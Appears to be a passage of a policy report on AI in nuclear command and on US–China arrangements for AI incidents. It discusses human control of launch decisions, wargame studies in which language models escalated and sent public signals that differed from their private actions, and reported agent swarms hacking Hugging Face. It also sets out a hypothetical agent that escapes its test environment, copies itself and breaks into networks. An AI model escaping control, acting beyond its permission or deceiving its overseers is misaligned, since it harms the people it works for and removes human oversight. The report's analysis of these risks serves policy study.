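| Step | What people and machines do | Where AI could help | Does the 2024 sentence apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, and radars track what follows | Telling a launch from sunlight or a fire | No |
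| Assess | Officers judge whether the warning is real and what is under attack | Combining sensor data and intelligence into one estimate | No |
| Plan options | Staff match possible responses to the attack | Drafting and ranking responses, predicting the enemy's reply | No |
| Decide | A leader orders a strike or holds back | Recommending a choice, or in theory making it | Yes |
| Transmit | Commanders encode the order and send it | Finding a route around damaged links | Unclear |
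| Execute | Crews check the order and launch | Changing targets, guiding weapons | Unclear |

The 2022 pledge could apply to all six steps, though each government decides which actions are "critical". The 2024 sentence clearly applies to only one, so a government could replace every officer in the first three steps with software and still keep its promise.

Those are also the steps where armed forces most want AI. A few weeks before the Lima meeting, General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded American nuclear forces, said AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. Much less is known about China's plans.

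Even at the moment of decision, human control can mean several things. Engineers describe a person as "in the loop" if a machine cannot act without their approval, and "on the loop" if it will act unless they stop it. A system that launched missiles unless a leader cancelled within five minutes would keep a person on the loop, but it would launch even if the leader were asleep or dead, so it would be odd to say that the leader had decided to use nuclear weapons.

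Cases in which leaders delegate the launch decision in advance are harder to classify. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which leaders could activate in a crisis. If its sensors registered nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. Since those officers still had to decide whether to launch, Perimeter would probably have satisfied the Lima sentence. A fully automatic version presumably would not, but a leader who switched one on could claim that he had made the human decision himself when he activated it, hours before the launch.

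### Deciding in ten minutes

The timeline below uses rounded, illustrative figures for an attack by land-based missiles that take 30 minutes to arrive.

| Minute | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The missiles leave their silos |
| 2 | Satellites report the launch |
| 6 | Officers judge that the warning is real |
| 11 | The leader is on the line and has heard a briefing |
| 21 | Last chance to order a launch before the attack arrives |
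| 26 | The country's own missiles leave their silos |
| 30 | The first warheads land |

The leader has ten minutes to decide, from minute 11 to minute 21. If a submarine fired from closer in and its missiles took 15 minutes to arrive, he would have to decide by minute 6, before anyone had briefed him.

Software could give him more time. If it cut the assessment from four minutes to one and the briefing from five minutes to two, the leader would be ready at minute 5, with 16 minutes to think in the first case and one minute in the second. Because a person with no time to think is hardly in control, anyone who wants meaningful human control should take this argument for using AI in NC3 seriously.

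But the leader also needs information on which to base his decision. In the faster version he might see an estimate that the attack is 97% certain, a count of incoming missiles and three ranked responses, with the second marked as the best. He cannot examine the satellite data himself. The officers who might have disputed the estimate had one minute instead of four, and may have been looking at a summary from the same software. He can still refuse, so a person formally makes the decision, but almost everything he knows about the attack came from a machine.

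A leader faces the deadline at minute 21 only if he wants to launch his silo-based missiles before the enemy can destroy them. If he trusts his submarines to survive, he can wait to see whether the warheads land and decide with much better information. Mutual vulnerability therefore does more to protect human judgement than a promise to keep humans in control of the launch decision.

A less dangerous decision has already gone wrong in this way. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported that during the war with Iran that spring, American commanders were told that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. They prepared to intercept it, but called the operation off after officials found that an analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's four anonymous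 sources said the intelligence report "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). That may be an exaggeration, and US Central Command did not immediately comment. Nobody had delegated any decision to a machine, and human reviewers caught the error in time, but the report had already circulated across the military.

### The 1983 false alarm

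Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who judged a missile warning false on 26 September 1983, also had only a few minutes. Shortly after midnight his screens showed one American missile, then four more, and the computer rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also did not fully trust the new satellite system, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he later said he had thought the odds were about even. The satellites had probably registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines.

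He was right to consider more than what was on the screen, because the chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If real attacks come on one day in 10,000, then over 10,000 days the system will give about ten false alarms and one true one, so an alarm has only about a 9% chance of being real. If a crisis made an attack a hundred times likelier, or one day in 100, there would be 100 true alarms over the same period and still about ten false ones, so an alarm would be real about 91% of the time.

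The sensors perform equally well in both cases. The answer changes with a judgement about politics, which Petrov made and his computer did not. The same arithmetic also shows how human judgement can go wrong, because people in a crisis tend to expect the worst. In the earlier example of two frightened governments, leaders were tempted to strike first once their suspicion passed 60%. An alarm in quiet times would leave them well below that threshold, but an alarm in a crisis would take them past it. Petrov's alarm came in the autumn of 1983, three weeks after the Korean airliner was shot down, and a more fearful officer might have believed it.

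The Petrov case is weaker evidence than people often claim. Petrov could not have launched anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him, and they could have waited for radar confirmation. Much of the story also depends on his own account, given years later. A single good decision cannot show how often officers get such decisions right, and people cause false alarms too. In November 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had run a training exercise on the live warning system.

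Better engineering might also have prevented the 1983 alarm. Petrov's doubts drew on a second kind of sensor, and a computer can also compare readings from two sensors. The case therefore supports having independent sources of warning as much as it supports having a person on duty.

Petrov's case is still a good argument for broader wording than the Lima statement's. His job was to assess warnings. Under the statement, a government could give that job to software as long as a person higher up still made the final decision.

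### Language models in simulated crises

The software in that job might be a simple classifier or a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested how language models handle a nuclear crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

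The two sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ran from surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Payne described them in words without numbering them, so the models had to work out which were more extreme. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to imitate an accident or a breakdown in command. Only the side whose action was changed knew that this was unintended, much as only Kennedy's government knew at first why a U-2 had strayed over Siberia.

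Payne found that the taboo against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but occurred. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew.

Time pressure sharply changed the results. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% with one. Payne describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games becoming willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. This is a concern for anyone testing an AI adviser without time pressure, since a real nuclear warning always comes with a deadline.

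These findings come from a game in which the models played leaders. Armed forces mostly want AI as an adviser, and a model may behave differently when advising a person who can argue back. Twenty-one games is a small sample, especially when divided among three models and seven scenarios. The game rewarded winning, Payne had described one of the two countries' leaders as tolerant of risk, and the simulated accidents could only make matters worse. No people played, so the results cannot show that human leaders would have been more careful. The companies have since released stronger models.

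Earlier work partly fills the gap. As Payne summarises it, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis in 2024, and found the models significantly more aggressive and easily swayed by how a scenario was framed. The same year, Rivera and colleagues found that models tended to escalate in simpler games. These studies give good reason not to let a current language model choose a response, and some reason to distrust one that ranks responses for a person. They provide little evidence about the narrower software that might help a satellite distinguish a missile from a cloud.

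### A cheap promise or a first norm?

The sceptical view of the Lima sentence is that the two leaders gave up something neither wanted. Sullivan's remark that no handover of launch decisions to AI was imminent supports this view. The Chinese system may not let a duty officer speak freely on the telephone, so it is unlikely to let a computer start a nuclear war. American presidents also closely guard their own authority over nuclear weapons. The sentence required neither military to change its procedures.

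Governments that do not want to automate nuclear launch now may want to later. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared a surprise strike that would kill its leaders, and a country with similar fears might reconsider automatic retaliation. China long planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, but according to the Pentagon it is now building the ability to launch on warning, which would leave its leaders very little time to decide. Automation could also be useful in bargaining. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when backed by an automated system, because people have less control over the system.

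If those pressures grow, it will have been sensible to get the promise early. In 1967, governments likewise banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed one there. That ban is in a binding treaty, yet American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites from orbit. The Biden–Xi promise offers much less protection because it is an unsigned sentence from a summit.

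The sceptics seem right that the sentence changed very little in 2024. The case for calling it a norm depends on what it does in future, and would be stronger if the two governments extended the promise to warning and assessment, where they have real reasons to automate and so would be giving something up. Chinese state television repeated the promise in 2026, which is a small sign that Beijing still considers it in force under a different American president.

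### What could show compliance

American satellites cannot show whether an officer or a program judged a warning, although they could show which way the Krasnoyarsk radar faced. Checking whether the Lima promise is kept therefore requires other evidence, most of which the two governments would have to volunteer. Negotiators face a similar difficulty with limits on advanced AI in general.

Published doctrine is the easiest evidence to obtain. In December 2024 Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. Such a text shows what a government intends, but not how its nuclear forces operate in practice. It also gives officials something to cite when a contractor proposes a system that conflicts with the policy.

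Exercises would provide better evidence. Suppose a command planted false warnings in 40 drills without telling the officers on duty. If the officers accepted 38 of them, they would be present but not in control of the system. If they caught 35, they would be providing a real check. Counting how often officers overrule the software is less useful, because a low figure could mean either that they defer to it or that it is good. Neither government would publish its score, but each could describe its method to the other without revealing how to fool its sensors.

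The two sides could also confirm that their leaders will always receive data from two kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radars, and that no single program processes both. That would preserve the independent check that Petrov had. They could also agree to report serious false alarms, as Washington and Moscow promised in 1971, since the United States and China have no such duty. They might use the separate channel for AI incidents that they agreed on in September 2026, if both governments decided that a false warning counted as an incident.

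Leaks will probably remain part of the evidence. The public learned about the Chinese ship because four people talked to American reporters. A similar mistake in the Chinese armed forces would be much less likely to reach a newspaper, so China's cleaner public record is not proof that it keeps the promise better.

### The UN votes and Russia's position

Other governments have tried to make human control a general rule. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. In it, the Assembly demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until countries eliminate nuclear weapons. The demand covers all six steps, but Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

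The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the text or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it abstained. The three Western powers rejected a demand that closely resembles their own 2022 pledge. The vote is poor evidence that any of them has changed its practice, because a government can keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons and still object when countries without such weapons tell it to. But the vote leaves outsiders relying on voluntary statements. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from an Indian think tank, describes the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states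 as one of the resolution's main limits.

The United States and Russia both opposed a second, broader resolution on AI in the military domain, which the committee passed that November by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russian diplomats have generally argued that existing law is enough.

Russia had no part in the Lima statement, but three days later Putin signed a revised nuclear doctrine under which the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. This is close in substance to what Biden and Xi promised, but Putin made no such promise to another country, and he can change the doctrine whenever he likes. Russia also inherited Perimeter, and the commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service. The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Putin and Xi promised in Shenzhen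 would be an obvious place to ask how much of Perimeter is automatic.

Countries without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control over these weapons. The 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning them repeated the call at a conference on 4 December 2026, as reported in Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend.

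### The understanding of November 2026

Trump and Xi may have gone further than Biden and Xi did. The day after they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him describing the agreement in three different ways in that interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, or super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI), that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

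These promises differ. The first would cover a drone choosing a target or a program deciding which radar signal to jam. The others cover only major actions, and Bessent did not explain what makes an action major. An automatic cyberattack on a command network might involve no troops and still frighten the other side more than a naval exercise. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who starts an operation and lets software run it has been involved.

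The understanding nevertheless extends beyond nuclear launch to the conventional and cyber operations in which armed forces are likely to use AI first. It could matter more in practice than the Lima sentence if both governments mean it.

It is uncertain whether they both do. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Beijing's published account of the meeting, Xi calls on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That is compatible with what Bessent described, but Xi was urging this, and the account mentions neither an agreement nor military decisions. In 2024 the two governments had at least published matching sentences. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week after the summit that neither side had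 explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent may have accurately reported a private exchange that Beijing preferred to leave out of its account. Or he may have mistaken a general remark about human control for a specific promise about military operations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and a sentence on the commitment in both governments' accounts would resolve the doubt.

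## Setting up a US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, two months before they met in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi made a more specific promise about AI. They announced a direct channel for AI incidents at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, and this time both governments put the promise in writing. An AI incident is a serious failure or misuse of an AI system, or a loss of control over one, but the governments haven't published an agreed definition or said who will answer the messages.

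### From Geneva to New York

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests the delegations differed because Washington wanted a specialised forum on safety, while Beijing seemed to see the talks as another way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. Beijing gave its science and industry ministries only a supporting role.

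Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of the Geneva talks as modest. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons followed six months later, but the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

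Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A Reuters story carried by ThePrint revealed that other OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website that spring and turned it into a bulletin board for AI agents. Relations over AI were also worsening. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by harvesting their output, which Beijing called groundless.

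The new talks took place within the trade negotiations. On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Before the meeting, the consultant Paul Triolo told Reuters that the two sides would probably try to agree on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier AI model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). The two governments have not published such a definition.

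### Two texts and a missed month

Within a week of the New York meeting, both governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match closely but not exactly.

| | White House | Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its establishment |
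| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI). The Chinese text does not mention this. The difference is only in wording for now, but it could come to affect which events count as incidents. If American officials used "SI" only for the most powerful systems, a break-in at a power company by a cheap, less powerful agent would count under the Chinese wording but might not under the American wording. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses a third phrase, "AI-related incidents", which could include an ordinary cyberattack by people who used AI to write the code.

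On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest public account of what the Americans wanted. According to The Straits Times, he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, and described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

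It is doubtful that the November session took place. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on the 19th. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that Trump told NBC afterwards that both men favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not gone into what these would be. Xinhua's account records Xi's appeal for more communication about AI risks but does not mention a session of the dialogue or the channel. Judging by AsiaOne's report, Bessent did not mention them either in his interview the next day, in which he described the understanding on military decisions.

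By early December neither government had announced that the dialogue had taken place or that the channel was open. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. If they postponed the session, their recurring dispute over technology could be the reason, since Washington had tightened restrictions on advanced chips three days before the summit.

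### What counts as an incident, and how serious it must be

The drafters could define an incident by listing possible causes, such as an AI agent escaping its operator's control, the theft of a powerful model, or the use of a model to attack a hospital or design a pathogen. Engineers can apply such a list quickly, but it would cover many events that concern only one country and miss any cause nobody had thought of.

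The two governments could instead define a reportable incident by harm, so that each reports whatever has damaged the other country. This protects domestic secrets better, but the report tends to come too late, because the victim usually knows about the damage already.

A third definition would cover any event that the other side could mistake for a deliberate act by a government. This comes closest to the purpose of crisis management, and it fits a Tsinghua University specialist's fear, raised in the newsletter AI Safety in China, that malfunctions could be misread. But an official would have to judge how the event looks to the other government, which Khrushchev's son thought neither leader could do in 1962.

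A combination would probably work best. The World Health Organization faced a similar problem with epidemics and gave governments four questions about an outbreak, such as whether it is unusual and whether it could spread abroad. Governments must report the outbreak if at least two answers are yes. For AI, the questions might be whether the system is acting outside its operator's control, whether it has entered or could enter foreign networks, whether a competent investigator could take it for a state's work, and whether it is still running. A duty officer could answer these at any hour without asking a minister.

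The threshold for reporting matters as much as the definition of an incident, and a government acting only in its own interest would set it higher than the two countries' common interest requires. Suppose, using invented figures, that a report causes the sender a loss of 1 in embarrassment and exposed secrets, while silence carries a chance *p* of a clash that would cause each country a loss of 50. A government that counts only its own losses will report when 50 × *p* is more than 1, or when *p* is above 2%. If it counted both countries' losses, it would report when 100 × *p* is more than 1, or when *p* is above 1%. In this example, a voluntary channel would miss incidents with a risk between 1% and 2%, which a notification duty could catch. The gap exists whenever a warning harms only the sender but benefits both countries.

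The nuclear risk reduction centres have coped with heavy traffic, apparently because most of it is routine. That weakens the usual argument against a low threshold, which is that staff will stop paying attention. An AI channel could likewise send minor reports in a weekly batch and use the alarm for only a few incidents. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua researcher, told Lim and Kok that the two sides should agree on how to classify incidents, as well as on contact points and emergency procedures.

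For some events, it will still be unclear which of two channels to use. Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI channel among the eight outcomes and the planned memorandum on military crises separately. If a software fault sends one side's armed drone towards the other side's ship, officers should not have to work out first whether it is an AI incident or a military one.

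### Who must report, and how soon

In 1971 Washington and Moscow promised to report accidents involving nuclear weapons that they themselves owned. But private companies build and run most advanced AI systems, so a government may learn about an incident late or from the newspapers. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the American proposal lacked a key element, private-sector involvement.

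One option is to leave companies out and let each government report what it happens to know. This needs no new law, and it suits an American president who has said he is reluctant to add guardrails. But it makes the channel unreliable, because a company that fears lawsuits or a falling share price has good reason to keep incidents quiet.

Alternatively, each country could require its developers to report to their own government, which would then decide what to pass on. This seems the best option, because only a government can credibly say that it did not order an attack. But companies would have to trust their government with the details.

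Developers could also talk to each other directly, as network security teams in different countries have done for decades. Engineers at two companies can identify a runaway agent much faster than two ministries can. But an American company's assurance that an incident was an accident will do little to reassure a Chinese general who suspects an American attack. OpenAI seemed to want something broader in September, when it called for secure channels among governments and operators of critical infrastructure, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

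China and the United States already set very different deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident and most other operators four. Congress chose 72 hours in a 2022 law on attacks against critical infrastructure. Americans can fairly say that early reports are often wrong, and that a government loses credibility if it keeps correcting itself. A US–China channel for AI incidents should therefore require a first notice within a few hours, in which "unknown" is an acceptable entry, and a fuller account some days later.

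### Proving who sent a message, and answering it

The AI system that caused an incident might be inside the networks that officials use to discuss it, and software can now imitate a minister's voice and face. The hotline's designers faced neither problem. These risks make video calls a poor choice for an AI incident channel, even though they are quick and friendly between officials who know each other.

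Text sent through a dedicated terminal with no internet connection is safer. The two governments could exchange keys by hand through their embassies, as Washington and Moscow did for the 1963 line, and use each key once. Even a powerful computer cannot decipher a message encrypted with a random key that is used only once. The receiver could also confirm an alarming message by a second route, such as a telephone call between named officers. This would take perhaps ten or fifteen minutes, and the two governments would have to agree on whether the receiver may act before it has confirmation.

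The 1963 memorandum did not require either side to reply. A government that admits to a serious failure may want a firmer commitment in return. The lightest duty would be to acknowledge the message within an hour, which is worth writing down because China has a record of leaving military calls unanswered. The next would be to pass technical details to the people defending the affected networks. Otherwise a notice could get no further than a ministry, as happened with Norway's notice of a rocket launch in 1995.

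The strongest version would bar the receiver of a notice from retaliating for a fixed period, say 24 hours, but a government planning an attack could send a false notice first to protect itself from retaliation for a day. A duty to ask a question before retaliating is harder to exploit, because the receiver can act as soon as it gets a bad answer. Both sides might also agree not to treat a notice as an admission of guilt or as grounds for sanctions, because otherwise their lawyers will advise them not to send one.

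### Keeping secrets

A useful warning about a model reveals something about it, perhaps what it can do, how its owner monitors it or which weaknesses it exploited. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said AI safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may help win support for the talks in Washington, but Chinese officials will see it too and will be more careful about what they disclose.

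American companies also worry that an American notice describing how an agent broke into a widely used program could show China's intelligence services how to do the same. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, and Western analysts suspect that some of these reports reach the intelligence services.

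A short form would limit how much the sender reveals. It would state when the incident began, which kinds of network are at risk, whether the government directed it, and how to recognise and block the system. It need not explain how the model works. If evidence is too sensitive to share immediately, the sender could transmit a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The fingerprint does not reveal the file, but changing one word in the file changes the fingerprint. If the sender releases the file later, the receiver can check that nobody has rewritten it.

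### An invented incident under two designs

In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing an AI agent that looks for spare computing power. Early one Saturday, the agent escapes its test environment, copies itself to rented servers in several countries, and begins breaking into other networks to find more machines. One of those networks belongs to a power company in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan. American warships happen to be exercising nearby.

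The loose design in the table resembles what the governments have announced so far, a channel that each side uses when it sees fit. Under the tight design, a company must tell its government within an hour of discovering such an incident. That government must send a first notice within the next two hours, and the other government must acknowledge it within an hour.

| Hour | Loose design | Tight design |
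| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The agent escapes | The agent escapes |
| 6 | Engineers notice and consult the company's lawyers | Engineers notice |
| 7 | The lawyers are still talking | The company tells the US government |
| 9 | The lawyers are still talking | Washington sends a first notice, with instructions for recognising and blocking the agent |
| 10 | The agent enters the Fujian network | It enters the network; Beijing acknowledges the notice and alerts operators |
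| 12 | Chinese investigators trace it to American servers | They trace it and find that it matches the notice |
| 20 | The company tells Washington; Beijing is already preparing to retaliate | Operators in both countries are blocking the agent |
| 32 | Washington's explanation arrives | Washington answers Beijing's remaining questions |

Under the loose design, Chinese leaders have evidence of an American attack for 20 hours before they receive an explanation, which by then sounds like an excuse. Under the tight design, they receive the explanation three hours before they see the evidence.

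The result depends heavily on the engineers noticing at hour 6. If they noticed nothing until hour 20, the warning would go out at hour 23, eleven hours after investigators had traced the agent. Such a delay is quite possible, because Reuters described swarms that acted for months without any human detecting them. A good design therefore needs a duty to answer questions as well as a duty to warn. At hour 12 Beijing could ask whether the agent was American, and Washington would have to reply within two hours, even if only to say that officials were checking.

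Beijing might also suspect that the "accident" was a cover story. Washington's assurance would prove little, since an attacker would give the same one. The instructions for blocking the agent would be better evidence, because an attacker would not want to disable its own weapon. They would still not be proof, since an attacker could give up one agent to protect another, and Chinese investigators would sensibly keep looking.

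### How such a channel is likely to fail

The channel is most likely to fail because the country where an incident starts says nothing. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl for almost three days, until after detectors at a Swedish power station had picked up the fallout. Embarrassment and confusion explain most of the delay, and both would be present after an AI incident. Other countries can measure fallout that drifts across their borders, but an AI agent can leave traces that point to the wrong country.

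False alarms do less harm at first. An engineer might mistake a criminal gang's software for a runaway agent, leading his government to send an urgent notice and apologise two days later. A few such mistakes are to be expected with a low threshold, but after the tenth, a duty officer may put off reading the next notice. Officials could track the share of urgent notices that turn out to be wrong and use their regular meetings to adjust the questions.

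Governments may also use the channel to gain an advantage. One could send an alarming notice to learn how quickly the other responds and which networks it checks first, or could complain about its rival's models instead of reporting incidents with its own. A warning line has been used to accuse before. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres for cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used that link to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The message was legitimate, but it was a threat rather than a notice. If most messages on the AI channel were complaints about Chinese firms copying American models, Beijing would soon stop answering promptly.

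Disputes over blame will last longer than the emergency. In June 2017 destructive software aimed at Ukraine spread around the world, and the American and British governments took almost eight months to publicly accuse the Russian military, which Russia still denies was responsible. Blame is harder to assign when an AI agent causes the damage, because the developer, the person who gave it the task, the owner of the servers and the government that failed to regulate them could all be responsible. The United States and China should probably use the channel in the first hours to stop the damage and leave blame to a later meeting, as the two navies did with their yearly reviews.

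### Rules for machines that meet

Rules of conduct, like those in the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, are meant to make incidents less likely, while a notice helps after one has happened. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), the American specialists Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military systems. Uncrewed ships and aircraft already operate near each other in the western Pacific, but the existing US–China rules assume that someone on board can use judgement.

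The naval text would need rewriting for uncrewed craft. It asked pilots to be cautious and ships to keep a safe distance but gave no figure, and a program needs one. If two uncrewed boats are required to stay 500 metres apart, investigators can check their logs afterwards to see which one broke the rule. But a captain who knows that a boat will always turn away at 500 metres can herd it wherever he likes, so its owner will want to keep the figure secret or allow exceptions.

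Other rules carry over more easily. Each side could mark or signal that a vessel is uncrewed, so that nobody mistakes its failure to answer the radio for defiance. Both could ban simulated attacks by autonomous systems. The case for such a ban is stronger than it was in 1972, because a targeted machine may be unable to tell a simulated attack from a real one. Each side could also keep a person on call who can take over, and share the radio frequencies for reaching that person.

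The naval model fits software much less well. Warships can see each other, whereas an intelligence agency's AI agent is supposed to stay hidden inside a foreign network. Submarines hide too, and the 1972 agreement did not cover them. The two governments might still agree to keep autonomous agents out of a few places, such as nuclear command networks. Neither could easily verify compliance, but an agent found there would break a clear rule, and its owner could not pass it off as normal spying.

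### The doubters' case

Sceptics point first to the rivalry. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes it very hard to take "aggressive action together". Harjani thinks the channel could easily be set up but would do little to slow the competition, and he doubts the two sides would use it effectively. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that the two leaders also differed in emphasis in Washington, where Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs on it. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes over AI chips continued in Shenzhen.

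Defenders reply that a channel requires less than sceptics suppose. In an interview published by Brookings (2026), which has run unofficial AI talks with Tsinghua for seven years, a participant named Edelman said such dialogue depends on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Sun agrees that both sides need only admit they share some vulnerabilities. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. All three have spent years on such dialogues and naturally believe in them, but the Cold War record supports their view. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline while they were adding to their nuclear arsenals, and nobody expected it to slow the buildup.

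The objection about use is harder to answer. China has left calls on military lines unanswered, and the United States does not yet require its companies to report enough for it to send a timely warning. Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks gives the channel powerful patrons in Bessent and He, who meet often, but either government could suspend it in a dispute over tariffs or chips. Treasury and commerce officials are also an odd choice to receive an urgent message about an attack on a power grid. The governments could keep the dialogue where it is and give the line to an office that is staffed day and night and does not handle trade.

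In *Before the first AI crisis*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology in California, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before such a crisis. They wrote hours before the White House announced the channel, and their advice still applies. A daily test of the new line would reveal no secrets and would require both governments to decide who will staff each end.

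## Agreeing limits on advanced AI and checking them

A channel for AI incidents helps only after a system has done something alarming. Some researchers want to hold back the most dangerous systems until people can control them, and the heads of several large American AI companies have wanted the same since September 2026. The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable choice in 1972, when each gave up a nationwide missile defence on condition that the other did too.

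The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this process had made progress drastically faster since about the summer and could outrun people's ability to control the results. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. That forecast is a guess, but there is outside evidence for the speed-up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

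### What the proposals would restrict

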